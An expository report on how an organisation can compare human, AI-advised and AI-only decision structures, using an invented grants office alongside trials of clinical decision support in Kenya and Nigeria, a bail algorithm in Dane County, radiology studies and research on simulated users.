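Experts disagree with each other even when they don't know which arm a file came from. In Penda's study, 108 doctors rated 5,666 visits, and about a quarter of the visits were each rated independently by two doctors. Their agreement on whether there was an error, measured by kappa, was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Noise like this usually makes two arms look more alike than they are.

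A bigger problem is that raters see only the record of a decision. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Some of the better ratings may have gone to clinicians who did the same things as their colleagues but wrote more of them down. AI graders don't solve this. When Korom and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of doctors to rate the notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors grew from 13 to 22 percent. They suggest this may be because an AI had already assessed the notes while the clinicians were writing them.

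The invented office would have the same problem with the cooker application. If the caseworker refuses it without phoning, the file will show only savings above the limit, and a panel would probably mark the refusal as correct. The panel could discover the brother's £900 only by phoning a sample of refused applicants.

### Deciding in advance what each error costs

Two arms often differ in the kind of error they make as well as the number. Suppose that advice leads to 20 fewer wrong refusals per 1,000 applications but 6 more wrong grants. With *G* and *R* again as the costs of a wrong grant and a wrong refusal, advice is better only if

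20 · *R* > 6 · *G*, which means *G* < 3.3 · *R*.

After seeing this result, a manager could support their existing view of the AI by declaring a wrong grant five times as bad as a wrong refusal if they dislike it, or equally bad if they like it. The office should therefore fix the ratio before anyone sees the data, for instance by asking the people responsible for the scheme how many wrong grants they would accept to prevent one wrong refusal. It can then report the main result at that ratio, along with the range of ratios over which the conclusion holds, for readers who disagree with it.

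### Comparing error rates that nobody knows

The earlier arithmetic on double approval assumed that 800 of every 1,000 applicants were eligible, but a real office doesn't know this number. If the invented office follows up every grant after three months and establishes whether the household qualified, it learns how many of its grants were right but nothing about the people it refused. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. Bail decisions have the same problem, because once a judge has set cash bail, nobody can observe how the arrestee would have behaved if released without a deposit.

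Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment avoids this problem when we want to know whether advice reduces errors. Let *E* be the unknown number of eligible applicants per 1,000. If we randomly choose which applications come with advice, *E* is the same in both arms on average. Every eligible applicant receives either a proper grant or a wrong refusal, so the number of wrong refusals is *E* minus the number of proper grants.

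| Per 1,000 applications (invented) | Unaided | Advised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper grants | 720 | 740 | +20 |
| Wrong grants | 40 | 34 | −6 |
| Wrong refusals | *E* − 720 | *E* − 740 | −20 |
| All errors | *E* − 680 | *E* − 706 | −26 |

When the office subtracts one column from the other, *E* cancels, so errors fall by 26 per 1,000, or 2.6 percentage points, whether 750 or 950 applicants were eligible.

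The error rates themselves remain unknown. *E* must be at least 740, because the advised arm found that many eligible applicants, and at most 960, because the unaided arm found 40 who were ineligible. The error rate under unaided work could therefore be anywhere from 6 to 28 percent. The office can say that advice prevents 26 errors per 1,000 applications, but that could be anywhere from 9 to 43 percent of all errors.

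The same trick works when the two errors have different costs:

change in cost = *G* · (change in wrong grants) − *R* · (change in proper grants).

In the example this is −6 · *G* − 20 · *R*, so advice is better at any ratio. To estimate it, the office gives each wrong grant a score of *G*, each proper grant a score of −*R* and each refusal a score of zero, and compares the average score in the two arms. (With only 1,000 applications in each arm, the 2.6 points would come with a margin of error of almost 5 points either way, so a real trial would have to be several times larger.)

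### What has to be true for this to work

The method requires the office to choose at random which cases come with a recommendation. The office may vary the odds by type of case, as long as it knows them and every case has some chance of coming with a recommendation and some chance of coming without one.

The affected party must also not know the recommendation, as was intended for the arrestees in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that a judge could break this condition by telling an arrestee what the algorithm recommended, which might affect how the arrestee behaves afterwards. A household's eligibility for a grant is less vulnerable, since it is fixed before anyone decides. But the staff who carry out the follow-up should not know which arm a case was in either, or they may look harder for mistakes in one arm.

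Finally, a recommendation on one case must not change the decision on another (no interference). The Dane County researchers analysed only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible. It is harder to defend in an office where caseworkers apply what they learn from the AI to their unaided files, because the unaided arm then improves and the measured benefit of advice shrinks.

The method's definition of a correct decision is also limited. In the bail analysis, cash bail counts as correct if the arrestee would have offended when released without a deposit, even if he pays the bail and offends anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and say that accounting for both possible outcomes would require stronger assumptions.

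### Why AI alone can only be bounded

Running the AI silently shows what it would decide, but some of its results stay unknown if no applicant receives its decision. Suppose the AI would grant 770 of every 1,000 applications. Unaided caseworkers grant 710 of those, and the follow-up shows that 685 were proper and 25 wrong. They refuse the other 60, so nobody learns which of these applicants qualified. If all of them did, the AI alone would make 40 fewer errors than unaided caseworkers across all 1,000 applications. If none did, it would make 80 more.

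The advised arm narrows this range, because caseworkers who see the AI's recommendation grant more of the applications it favours. Suppose they grant 740 of the 770, 710 properly and 30 wrongly. That leaves 30 applications in doubt, and the AI alone would make somewhere between 30 fewer and 30 more errors than unaided caseworkers. This still doesn't show which decides better, and the office could find out only by paying some of the applicants whom its caseworkers would refuse.

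The range depends only on cases where the caseworker refuses an application that the AI would grant. When the caseworker grants an application that the AI would refuse, the follow-up shows who was right. The comparison with AI alone is therefore most informative when the AI is stricter than the caseworker.

### The Dane County bail trial

This was the situation in Dane County. The algorithm there, the Public Safety Assessment, uses an arrestee's age and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss a court date, commit a new crime or a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the hearings at which the judge saw the recommendation, and analysed 1,891 cases. When judges didn't see it, they released 195 people for whom it proposed cash bail, and set cash bail for only 89 people for whom it proposed release.

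Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but they were not significantly more accurate on any of the three outcomes.

The algorithm alone did worse than the judges, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. With both kinds of error weighted equally, its error rate was significantly higher for violent crime. The paper's introduction makes the same claim about missed court dates, but the detailed results don't support it. Ben-Michael and colleagues then varied the relative weight of the errors. For violent crime, the judge alone was preferable if an unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a violent crime. Many people would consider the violent crime more than three times as bad as the unnecessary bail, and for them the trial is inconclusive. For missed court dates, the threshold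 was 1.63. The algorithm alone was not shown to be better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

These interim results cover around 40 percent of the cases enrolled, and the algorithm is simple. The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model, on the same information, and it too was harsher than the judges. Llama 3 is old by now, but the approach is useful because the office can evaluate a new AI on data from an old trial, provided it can run the AI on the same files.

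### When judges overrule an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied another group of judges and found less support for human discretion. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to highly salient events.

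This study is quasi-experimental rather than randomised. Ben-Michael and colleagues list it among those that rely on cases reaching stricter and more lenient judges more or less by chance. If that holds, the people a lenient judge releases show how similar people before a strict judge would have fared if released. The assumption is plausible for many courts, but it isn't guaranteed as it would be under random assignment.

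The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. This study measured misconduct among released defendants. The Dane County trial found no clear difference between the judges and the algorithm on that kind of error, but the algorithm did worse on unnecessary bail. The places and algorithms also differ. For the invented office, the most useful lesson is probably how much the judges differed from one another. An average over 60 caseworkers could hide a few whose overrides are excellent, so the office should record who made each decision. But it will need many overrides per person to tell skill from luck.

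### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

A later randomised trial of AI Consult collected all four kinds of measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. They saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The AI commented on the officer's notes unprompted, and the officer could accept, adapt or ignore its comments. The trial compared unaided work with advice in the form of a second opinion.

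The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two doctors from a panel of six reviewed each reported event. The patients, callers and panel did not know which arm each patient was in.

| Result | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95 percent interval) |
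|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2 percent) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 17 patients | 14 patients | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Comprehensive notes | – | – | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. The odds ratio is the odds in the AI arm divided by the odds in the other arm, so a ratio below 1 means the event was less likely with AI. For the notes, a ratio above 1 means better ratings with AI.

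Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits clearly preferred the notes and treatment plans of officers with the AI. But the difference in treatment failure was not statistically significant, and researchers detected no change in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or in how officers managed high blood pressure and child malnutrition. The panel found no serious adverse events caused by the AI, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

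The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both arms. The language model cost 4 US cents per patient, which doesn't include the full cost of owning and running the system. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, but the researchers added that analysis after the trial.

One possible reason better notes didn't clearly lead to healthier patients is that much of the AI's good advice never reached them. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the AI's output safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them. Officers followed the advice fully in only about 20 percent of cases and partly in another 57 percent. The panel thought officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified only 28 percent of the time.

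### Why the raw rates and the odds ratio disagree

Treatment failed for a higher share of patients in the AI arm (2.2 percent against 2.0), yet the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours the AI. This is probably because the two arms' patients were split differently across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, officers with the AI saw 329 of the patients in the analysis and officers without it saw 24. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585. The adjusted analysis accounts for both the clinic and the officer. If officers with the AI happened to work more at clinics where treatment often fails, the raw comparison makes the AI look worse than it is.

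Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0 percent) | 58 of 2,000 (2.9 percent) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 20 of 2,000 (1.0 percent) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8 percent) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0 percent) | 66 of 3,000 (2.2 percent) |

The AI does better at each clinic and worse overall, because two thirds of its patients are at the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. That it happened in Kenya is an inference from the uneven spread of patients, but another result supports it: at 14 of the 16 clinics, the estimated effect favoured the AI. (Those estimates come from one statistical model that pulls them towards each other, so they aren't 14 independent confirmations.)

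The adjusted figure deserves more weight than the raw one, but it doesn't show that the AI worked, because its interval runs from a 45 percent reduction in the odds of failure to an 8 percent increase.

### Why rare outcomes need very large trials

The number of failures matters more than the number of patients in a trial like this, and there were 196 among more than 9,000 patients. If the AI had no effect and the arms were equal in size, chance alone could easily split 196 failures into 85 and 111, so a real reduction of a fifth would be hard to distinguish from chance.

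The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is a very large effect for software that gives advice. By the standard formula, reliably detecting an odds ratio of 0.77 would take almost 40,000 patients. For death and hospital admission, the estimate from simulations was more than 100,000, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

An office with a rare outcome therefore has to choose between measuring that outcome, which takes far more cases, and using expert ratings, which may reflect the quality of the notes rather than the decisions. The invented office is better placed because wrong grants and refusals are much more common than treatment failures. If it used homelessness as its main outcome, it would have the same problem as the Kenyan clinics.

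### The earlier study of the same tool

The more optimistic claims about AI Consult come from Penda's study in early 2025, which was also randomised. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. According to the doctors who rated the sample, clinicians with AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

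The results for patients were inconclusive here too. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had this information for fewer than 40 percent of patients. The two studies' results are more alike than their headlines, since both found better-rated records and no clear effect on health.

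The two studies tested slightly different things, however. In the earlier study, Penda began a campaign after the first month to get clinicians to act on the alerts. It coached them individually and showed them how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 percent before the campaign and 13 percent during it. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. Korom and colleagues were thus measuring AI plus coaching, while Agweyu and colleagues measured something closer to AI by itself. The effect on clinicians' time also differed. In the earlier study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes of a clinician's time with AI and 13.0 without.

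The earlier study may have affected the later trial. During the study, the share of AI-group visits in which the AI's first signal was red fell from 45 to 35 percent, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. The study ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began at the same chain on 22 April. Some officers in the trial's unaided arm may therefore have used the tool shortly before the trial, which would make the two arms look more alike.

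OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the earlier study, selected the raters and supplied several of the study's authors. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda technical help and computing credits but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. The trial is stronger evidence than the earlier study in its funding, blinding and follow-up.

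A clinic that measured success by how few patients sought care elsewhere would be rewarding bad prescribing. In the earlier study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 percent) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3 percent). Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they felt they had got the medicine they needed.

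### Choosing a structure by type of case

The office can use different structures for different groups of applications. Because it assigned advice at random, it can compare error rates in the same way within any group it can identify before a decision. Suppose that in the invented office, 700 of every 1,000 applicants have savings far from the limit, and advice prevents 36 errors among them. Among the other 300, whose savings are close to the limit, advice causes 10 extra errors, perhaps because it discourages phone calls. Together these give the 26 errors prevented per 1,000 applications. If the office shows the AI's advice only for the 700, it prevents 36 errors instead of 26.

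Ben-Michael and colleagues searched the Dane County data for a rule of this kind, with new crime as the outcome. They considered only simple rules based on the three risk scores. If raising a score switched the advice on in some cases, it could not switch the advice off in others. The best rule showed judges the recommendation only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were fairly high and the algorithm had flagged a risk of violence. This would reduce the error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

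They also looked for cases in which the judge should simply follow the algorithm. Since the results of AI alone are known only within a range, they assigned a case to the algorithm only if that would reduce errors even on the least favourable assumption. The resulting rule covered much the same extreme cases and gained only 0.4 points, so sorting the cases hardly seems worth the effort for this algorithm.

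The Kenyan data offer some evidence of larger differences. In visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, clinicians with AI made 32 percent fewer diagnostic errors, twice the reduction across all visits. Penda could make this comparison because it ran the AI silently for clinicians without access to it. But the alerts depend on what the clinician writes, and clinicians with AI had learned to write notes that triggered fewer of them, so visits with a red alert aren't quite comparable between the groups. Grouping cases by something fixed before the caseworker opens the file, such as an applicant's bank balance, avoids this problem.

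The greater danger is mistaking luck for a pattern. With 300 near-limit applications in each arm, the margin of error is almost 9 percentage points, and the 10 extra errors amount to only 3.3 points. An office that checks 20 ways of dividing its applications will probably find one in which advice appears to do harm. It should name a few groups before the trial, or look for a rule for when to give advice in half of the data and test it on the other half. If the rule holds there too, the office can use its next trial to compare the rule with giving advice on every application.

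## What simulated and past cases can and cannot show

A live trial takes thousands of cases, and if one arm decides worse, the people in that arm bear the cost. An organisation may therefore want to test its structures first on cases where nothing depends on the answer. Four different methods go by the name of simulation:

| Method | In the invented grants office | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Written vignettes | Researchers invent applications, such as the one for the cooker | Real caseworkers, with or without AI |
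| Replay | The office takes last year's files out of the archive | Real caseworkers, the AI or both, for a second time |
| Silent running | The AI also decides today's applications, and the office stores its answers unseen | Caseworkers, as usual |
| Simulated users | A language model plays the applicant or the caseworker | Depends on the part the model plays |

Silent running is the only one of these methods that uses today's applications, but because nobody sees the AI's answers, it tests only the structure in which the AI decides alone. A simulated user can be either an applicant or a caseworker. The model has to behave like someone who needs a cooker in the first role, and trust and distrust the AI as real caseworkers do in the second. It could be good at one role and bad at the other.

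### What these methods offer

Whoever writes the cooker vignette knows about the brother's £900, and so knows that a refusal is wrong. The vignette involves no follow-up and avoids the problem of selective labels. That problem remains in a replay of past cases, so the office needs a panel to decide the right answer for applications it refused.

The office can also put the same case through every structure, which saves a lot of work. In the earlier calculation, the office needed about 2,600 applications in each arm to detect a fall in wrong decisions from 20 to 17 percent. Suppose instead that it has each file decided once without advice and once with it. If 6 percent of files go wrong only without advice and 3 percent only with it, about 780 files are enough. The saving shrinks if different caseworkers make the two decisions, because some of the differences will then come from the caseworkers.

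Vignettes let researchers study rare cases without a long wait. If one application in 200 involves someone else's money, the office receives four or five such applications a week and needs about five months to collect 100. Researchers can write 100 in a few days. They can also include dangerous cases, because no applicant goes without a cooker if an untested AI refuses a vignette.

Finally, vignettes can fully measure how AI performs alone, which the Dane County trial could only bound. The best-known example, now dated, is the ordinary-chatbot trial whose written cases Everett and colleagues reused. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) reported that among 50 doctors, those given GPT-4 scored 76.3 percent and the others 73.7 percent (not a significant difference), while GPT-4 alone scored above 92 percent. But someone had already examined those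 patients, selected the important findings and written them up clearly. The 92 percent therefore measures how well GPT-4 reasoned about a well-prepared file and doesn't show how it would have done with a patient and no file.

### The same X-rays with and without AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used replay on a much larger scale. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. They separately varied whether the radiologist saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI's predictions were based only on the X-ray.

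In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. The gap seems to have been long enough, because the radiologists' answers moved towards an AI prediction they could see at the time but not towards one they had seen in a previous session.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when they ruled out a disease with high confidence and did harm when they were uncertain. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average distance from the correct answer by 4 percent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also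 treated them as independent evidence, although the predictions and the radiologists' own readings were based on the same X-rays. They estimate that the best arrangement would send most patients either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI.

This is a strong study of how people use advice, but the AI is an academic model from 2019. The correct answers were the averaged judgements of five specialists who had seen the clinical history, which probably favours radiologists who saw it too. No patient was treated under the recommended arrangement, so its benefit has only been calculated.

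### Information that never reached the file

The radiologists who read the clinical history had information that the AI lacked. In the cooker case, the information isn't in the file until someone phones. If last year's caseworker made the call, her note about the brother is available to everyone in a replay, including the AI. If she didn't, nobody in the replay can find out about him. Either way, the replay can't show the benefit of a structure that makes people phone. Its results are therefore likely to be biased towards AI alone and towards human approval of drafts that the AI bases on the file. A vignette can partly correct this by letting caseworkers request a phone call that takes ten minutes of their time.

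Judges who see only the file, like Penda's raters, have a related problem. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then wrote a revised plan after receiving comments from a language model. Neither plan was used. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without being told which one the AI had influenced. Research staff also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections.

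The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients in response to the AI, and after 95 percent of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64 percent of the unassisted plans and in almost as many of the assisted ones. Assisted plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine and slightly more likely to include a useless test. The AI's comments led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive, and to order 27 more anaemia tests, only one of which was positive.

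Academic physicians who had only the written records reviewed plans for 59 patients and found that the share with errors was 16 percentage points lower among the assisted plans. The clinic physicians, rating plans for the same patients, found a drop of 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. Abaluck and colleagues leave open which group was right. The academics had more training and may have seen long-term risks more clearly, but the clinic physicians had met the patients.

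The 59 patients were not a random sample, so the 16 points shouldn't be applied to the other patients. But the study does support the suspicion that judging from the file favours advice over unaided work. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult also supports it, because notes were rated better with the tool but it had no clear effect on treatment failure.

Missing information explained only a small part of the AI's problems in Kano. When the researchers ran it again with the physicians' observations in place of the health workers', its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but its suggestions about medicines barely changed. Per 100 patients, test suggestions that brought the plan closer to the physician's rose from 37 to 47, and those that took it further away fell from 49 to 42. An office can run the same check by adding what it learned from phone calls to a sample of old files and counting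 how many of the AI's decisions change.

### Whether people decide differently in a study

People may try less hard when nothing depends on their answer, or harder because researchers are watching. If they try less, unaided work suffers most and the AI looks better than it should. Radiology is well suited to testing for such effects because radiologists can read the same images in the clinic and again in a study.

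*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared how nine experienced radiologists read screening mammograms in the clinic and in a laboratory study. They did significantly better in the clinic, and their results there also varied less from one radiologist to another.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found something closer to the opposite. Ten expert readers each reread about 200 mammograms that they had reported in practice. Their new answers agreed with their old ones almost as well as other readers' answers did when those readers read the same images twice under identical conditions, and accuracy tended to be higher in the study than in practice. Soh and colleagues suggest that readers in the earlier research may have done better in the clinic because they had computer aids or extra images there. Agreement fell when Soh and colleagues withheld patients' previous mammograms.

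Their own result has a weakness, however. They designed each set to include 10 cancers the reader had found in the clinic and 10 the reader had missed, although some sets had fewer missed ones. A reader who had found only half the cancers the first time was likely to improve on a second attempt, even if the study had no effect on effort. An office that replays the files its caseworkers got wrong will see the same improvement, and might credit it to the AI if the replay has no unaided arm.

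In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the X-rays at Stanford. Offering a random subset of participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Together, these studies show that the information available in a study has to match what people have in their actual work, but not that people are generally careless or generally sharper in a study.

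None of them tested two decision structures both in a study and in live work, which is the comparison an office most needs. If a study made everyone 5 points less accurate, the structures would still rank in the same order. The order might change if consequences affect how people treat the AI. Albright's bail judges, for example, seemed to follow lenient recommendations partly because a recommendation protected them from some of the consequences of a mistake. Nobody needs that protection on a vignette, so a simulation may underestimate how often caseworkers will accept the AI's mistakes. That would make both advice and human approval look better than they are.

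### The real frequency of rare cases

Researchers usually add difficult cases to a test set so that there are errors to find. This can reverse whether human approval appears to help. Suppose that in the invented office an approver catches 80 percent of the AI's wrong drafts and spoils 5 percent of the right ones.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts caught | Right drafts spoiled | Effect of the approver |
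|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half of the drafts wrong | 500 | 400 | 25 | 375 fewer errors |
| Live work, 5 percent of the drafts wrong | 50 | 40 | 48 | 8 more errors |

Researchers can correct for this by weighting each kind of case by how often it occurs in live work. But this works only if the approver would still catch 80 percent of wrong drafts when she saw one a day instead of one in every two files. She may well catch fewer, and then the corrected results would still make human approval look better than it is.

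Breast screening offers indirect evidence that behaviour on such sets doesn't carry over well to practice. About 7 in 1,000 screened women have cancer. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) gave 83 American radiologists sets of 109 mammograms, with either 15 or 30 cancers in each, and compared their scores with their records in practice. On the sets with 15 cancers that were hard to spot, radiologists who found more cancers also tended to find more in practice, but the correlation was only 0.46 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). On the sets with 30, the correlations were close to zero.

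Part of the weakness comes from the clinical records. Radiologists see few cancers, and the records included an average of 26 per radiologist and only 10 for some, so chance makes the comparison less precise. Even so, Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that test sets reflect practice better when cancers are few and difficult. An office selecting or training approvers on simulated drafts should probably keep wrong drafts rare, even though it will need more drafts in total.

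### Workload and months of practice

Simulations often involve less time pressure than office work. Agarwal and colleagues set no time limit, and their radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. Without a queue, the approver reads the bank statement and the second caseworker considers every objection carefully. This is likely to favour human approval and AI approval, which both depend on careful checking, though there is little direct evidence for this. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million live mammogram readings in Norway to examine how performance changes within a batch. An office can get closer to real conditions by mixing replayed files into an ordinary working day, provided the resulting decisions do not reach applicants.

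A one-day simulation could bias the results in either direction. Caseworkers haven't had time to learn where the AI goes wrong, which makes advice look worse than it might after six months. They also haven't had time to get bored with approving correct drafts, which makes human approval look better. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists became faster with practice but no more accurate. Most of them read only 60 or 100 cases, though, and none read more than 240, so the study can't show what happens over months. In Penda's earlier study, clinicians received fewer red alerts as the weeks went by, a change that would not have been visible in a single session.

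### People who answer back

When a simulation uses old files, applicants can't explain, plead or complain. This puts structures in which a caseworker talks to applicants at a disadvantage compared with those that give applicants little chance to speak, such as AI alone. But pressure from applicants can also lead people to make worse decisions. Abaluck and colleagues point out that their health workers faced no pressure from patients and had no reason to raise the clinic's revenue, so the study may understate how much unnecessary treatment they normally give and make unaided work look better than it is.

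An AI that does well on a written case can also do worse when people consult it in conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine*, asked 1,298 people in Britain what they would do in invented medical scenarios. When given the scenarios directly, language models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who discussed the scenarios with the same models named one in fewer than 35 percent, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. The models are old by current standards, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

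Bean and colleagues also used language models to simulate the participants. These simulated conversations did not predict the difficulties that real participants had. The comparison is useful because both versions used invented scenarios and differed only in whether the participants were real.

A later study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain why. In it, 451 people acted as customers of an airline or a shop and dealt with an AI agent, and the same 165 tasks were then run with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and rarely showed real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people would object. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance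 to real users, the best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

In the grants office, a simulated applicant of this kind would mention her brother's £900 in her first message, though a real one may not realise it matters. The simulation would therefore favour having the AI work alone, because the AI would never have to ask about the money.

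But the errors go in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users underestimated an agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were worst at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. This is a serious defect for an office whose applicants speak in many different ways, because the simulation could miss the people a structure serves badly.

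The most favourable result for simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. When the simulated users received a profile of a person's background and writing style, their ratings of AI assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings. This is good enough to help a developer choose between assistants. It may not hold for grant decisions, because a refused applicant and a grants office often want different things, unlike a pupil and a tutor.

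Simulated caseworkers look even less promising. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) repeated an experiment with language models in place of the human participants, who had seen the beginning of an AI's answer and chosen whether to rely on it or look the answer up. One small model never relied on the AI. Another usually did, even when the answer began with strong doubt, which had discouraged most people from relying on it. Even the closest model missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Wang and Hu checked only one experiment, with older open models, and had to reconstruct some of its details. But overreliance is one of the main ways the structures differ, and errors this large would hide the differences an office is looking for.

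### Using simulation as a filter

The best argument for simulation is that testing every option live would take too long. If the invented office had six versions of its structures to test, at 2,600 applications each, a live trial would take more than 17 weeks, and allowing for the extra comparisons would make it longer. Replaying past cases could narrow the six to two or three within days. It could also reveal, before any applicant receives a letter, that an AI misreads the savings rule.

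Screening structures on simulated or past cases may reject the one that would have worked best. For example, one version of the AI advice might tell caseworkers to phone applicants whose savings are near the limit. Caseworkers can't make those calls in a replay of past cases, so the replay can't show whether calling helps.

| Wrong decisions (invented) | In replay | In live work |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | 23 percent | 20 percent |
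| Advice with phone calls | 24 percent | 16 percent |
| Human approval | 18 percent | 22 percent |

An office that trusted the replay would keep human approval, which is the worst of the three in live work, and drop the best.

Wrongly dropping a structure is worse than wrongly keeping one, because the next stage can still expose a structure that should have been dropped, but the office will probably never find out that it dropped a good one. The office should therefore drop a structure only when it fails under conditions that favour it. A quiet room and many wrong drafts favour human approval, so if approvers still miss most of the wrong drafts there, the office can give up on that version. A replay puts advice with phone calls at a disadvantage, so a poor result there is only weak evidence against it.

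A filter also tests only the version of a structure that someone wrote down. An office that dropped AI advice after the GPT-4 trial would have missed the more structured version that Everett and colleagues tested. An office should at least try a second version before it drops a whole structure.

### From replay to a live pilot

Each stage in the invented office can settle some questions and should leave others to the next.

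| Stage | What it may decide | What it can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and vignettes | Which AI version to use, which rules are unworkable, which structures fail even under favourable conditions | Which structure is best |
| Silent running | Whether the AI copes with today's applications, and how many disagreements to expect | How caseworkers will respond to the AI |
| Live pilot | Whether staff follow the rules, and whether a problem is serious enough to stop | Small differences in quality |

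For the replay, the office should use files dated after the AI's training data ends, or at least files the supplier has never had. Otherwise the AI may have learned from the decisions it is supposed to make. The office should also include refused applications, and phone some of those applicants if it still can.

Silent running then shows whether the replay gave too favourable a result. Current applications may contain blurred photographs of bank statements, or fall under a rule that changed last month. If the AI and the caseworkers disagree on 208 of every 1,000 applications, as in the earlier example, four weeks will produce about 750 disagreements. The office can phone a random sample of these applicants to find out whether the AI or the caseworker was right, and a smaller sample of those on whom both agreed, in case both were wrong. It can also check whether the second caseworker would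 have enough time. The AI's answers must stay out of the files throughout.

The office could add a stage modelled on the Nigerian study. One caseworker would use AI to prepare a decision on a live application, and a colleague who hasn't seen that decision would make the one that counts. This would show how staff respond to the AI on current cases without exposing applicants to the result, but it would take two people per application, and the AI-assisted decision would still have no consequences.

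In a live pilot, the decisions affect real households. Ten caseworkers who each decide 15 applications a week will handle 600 in four weeks, or 300 in each of two arms. Even if a panel could grade every decision correctly, the margin of error on the difference between the arms would be more than 6 percentage points either way, so a 3-point improvement could easily look like a decline. The office should therefore set out in advance what would make it stop the pilot, such as a run of eligible households refused by mistake, and otherwise go on to the full trial whichever arm is ahead.

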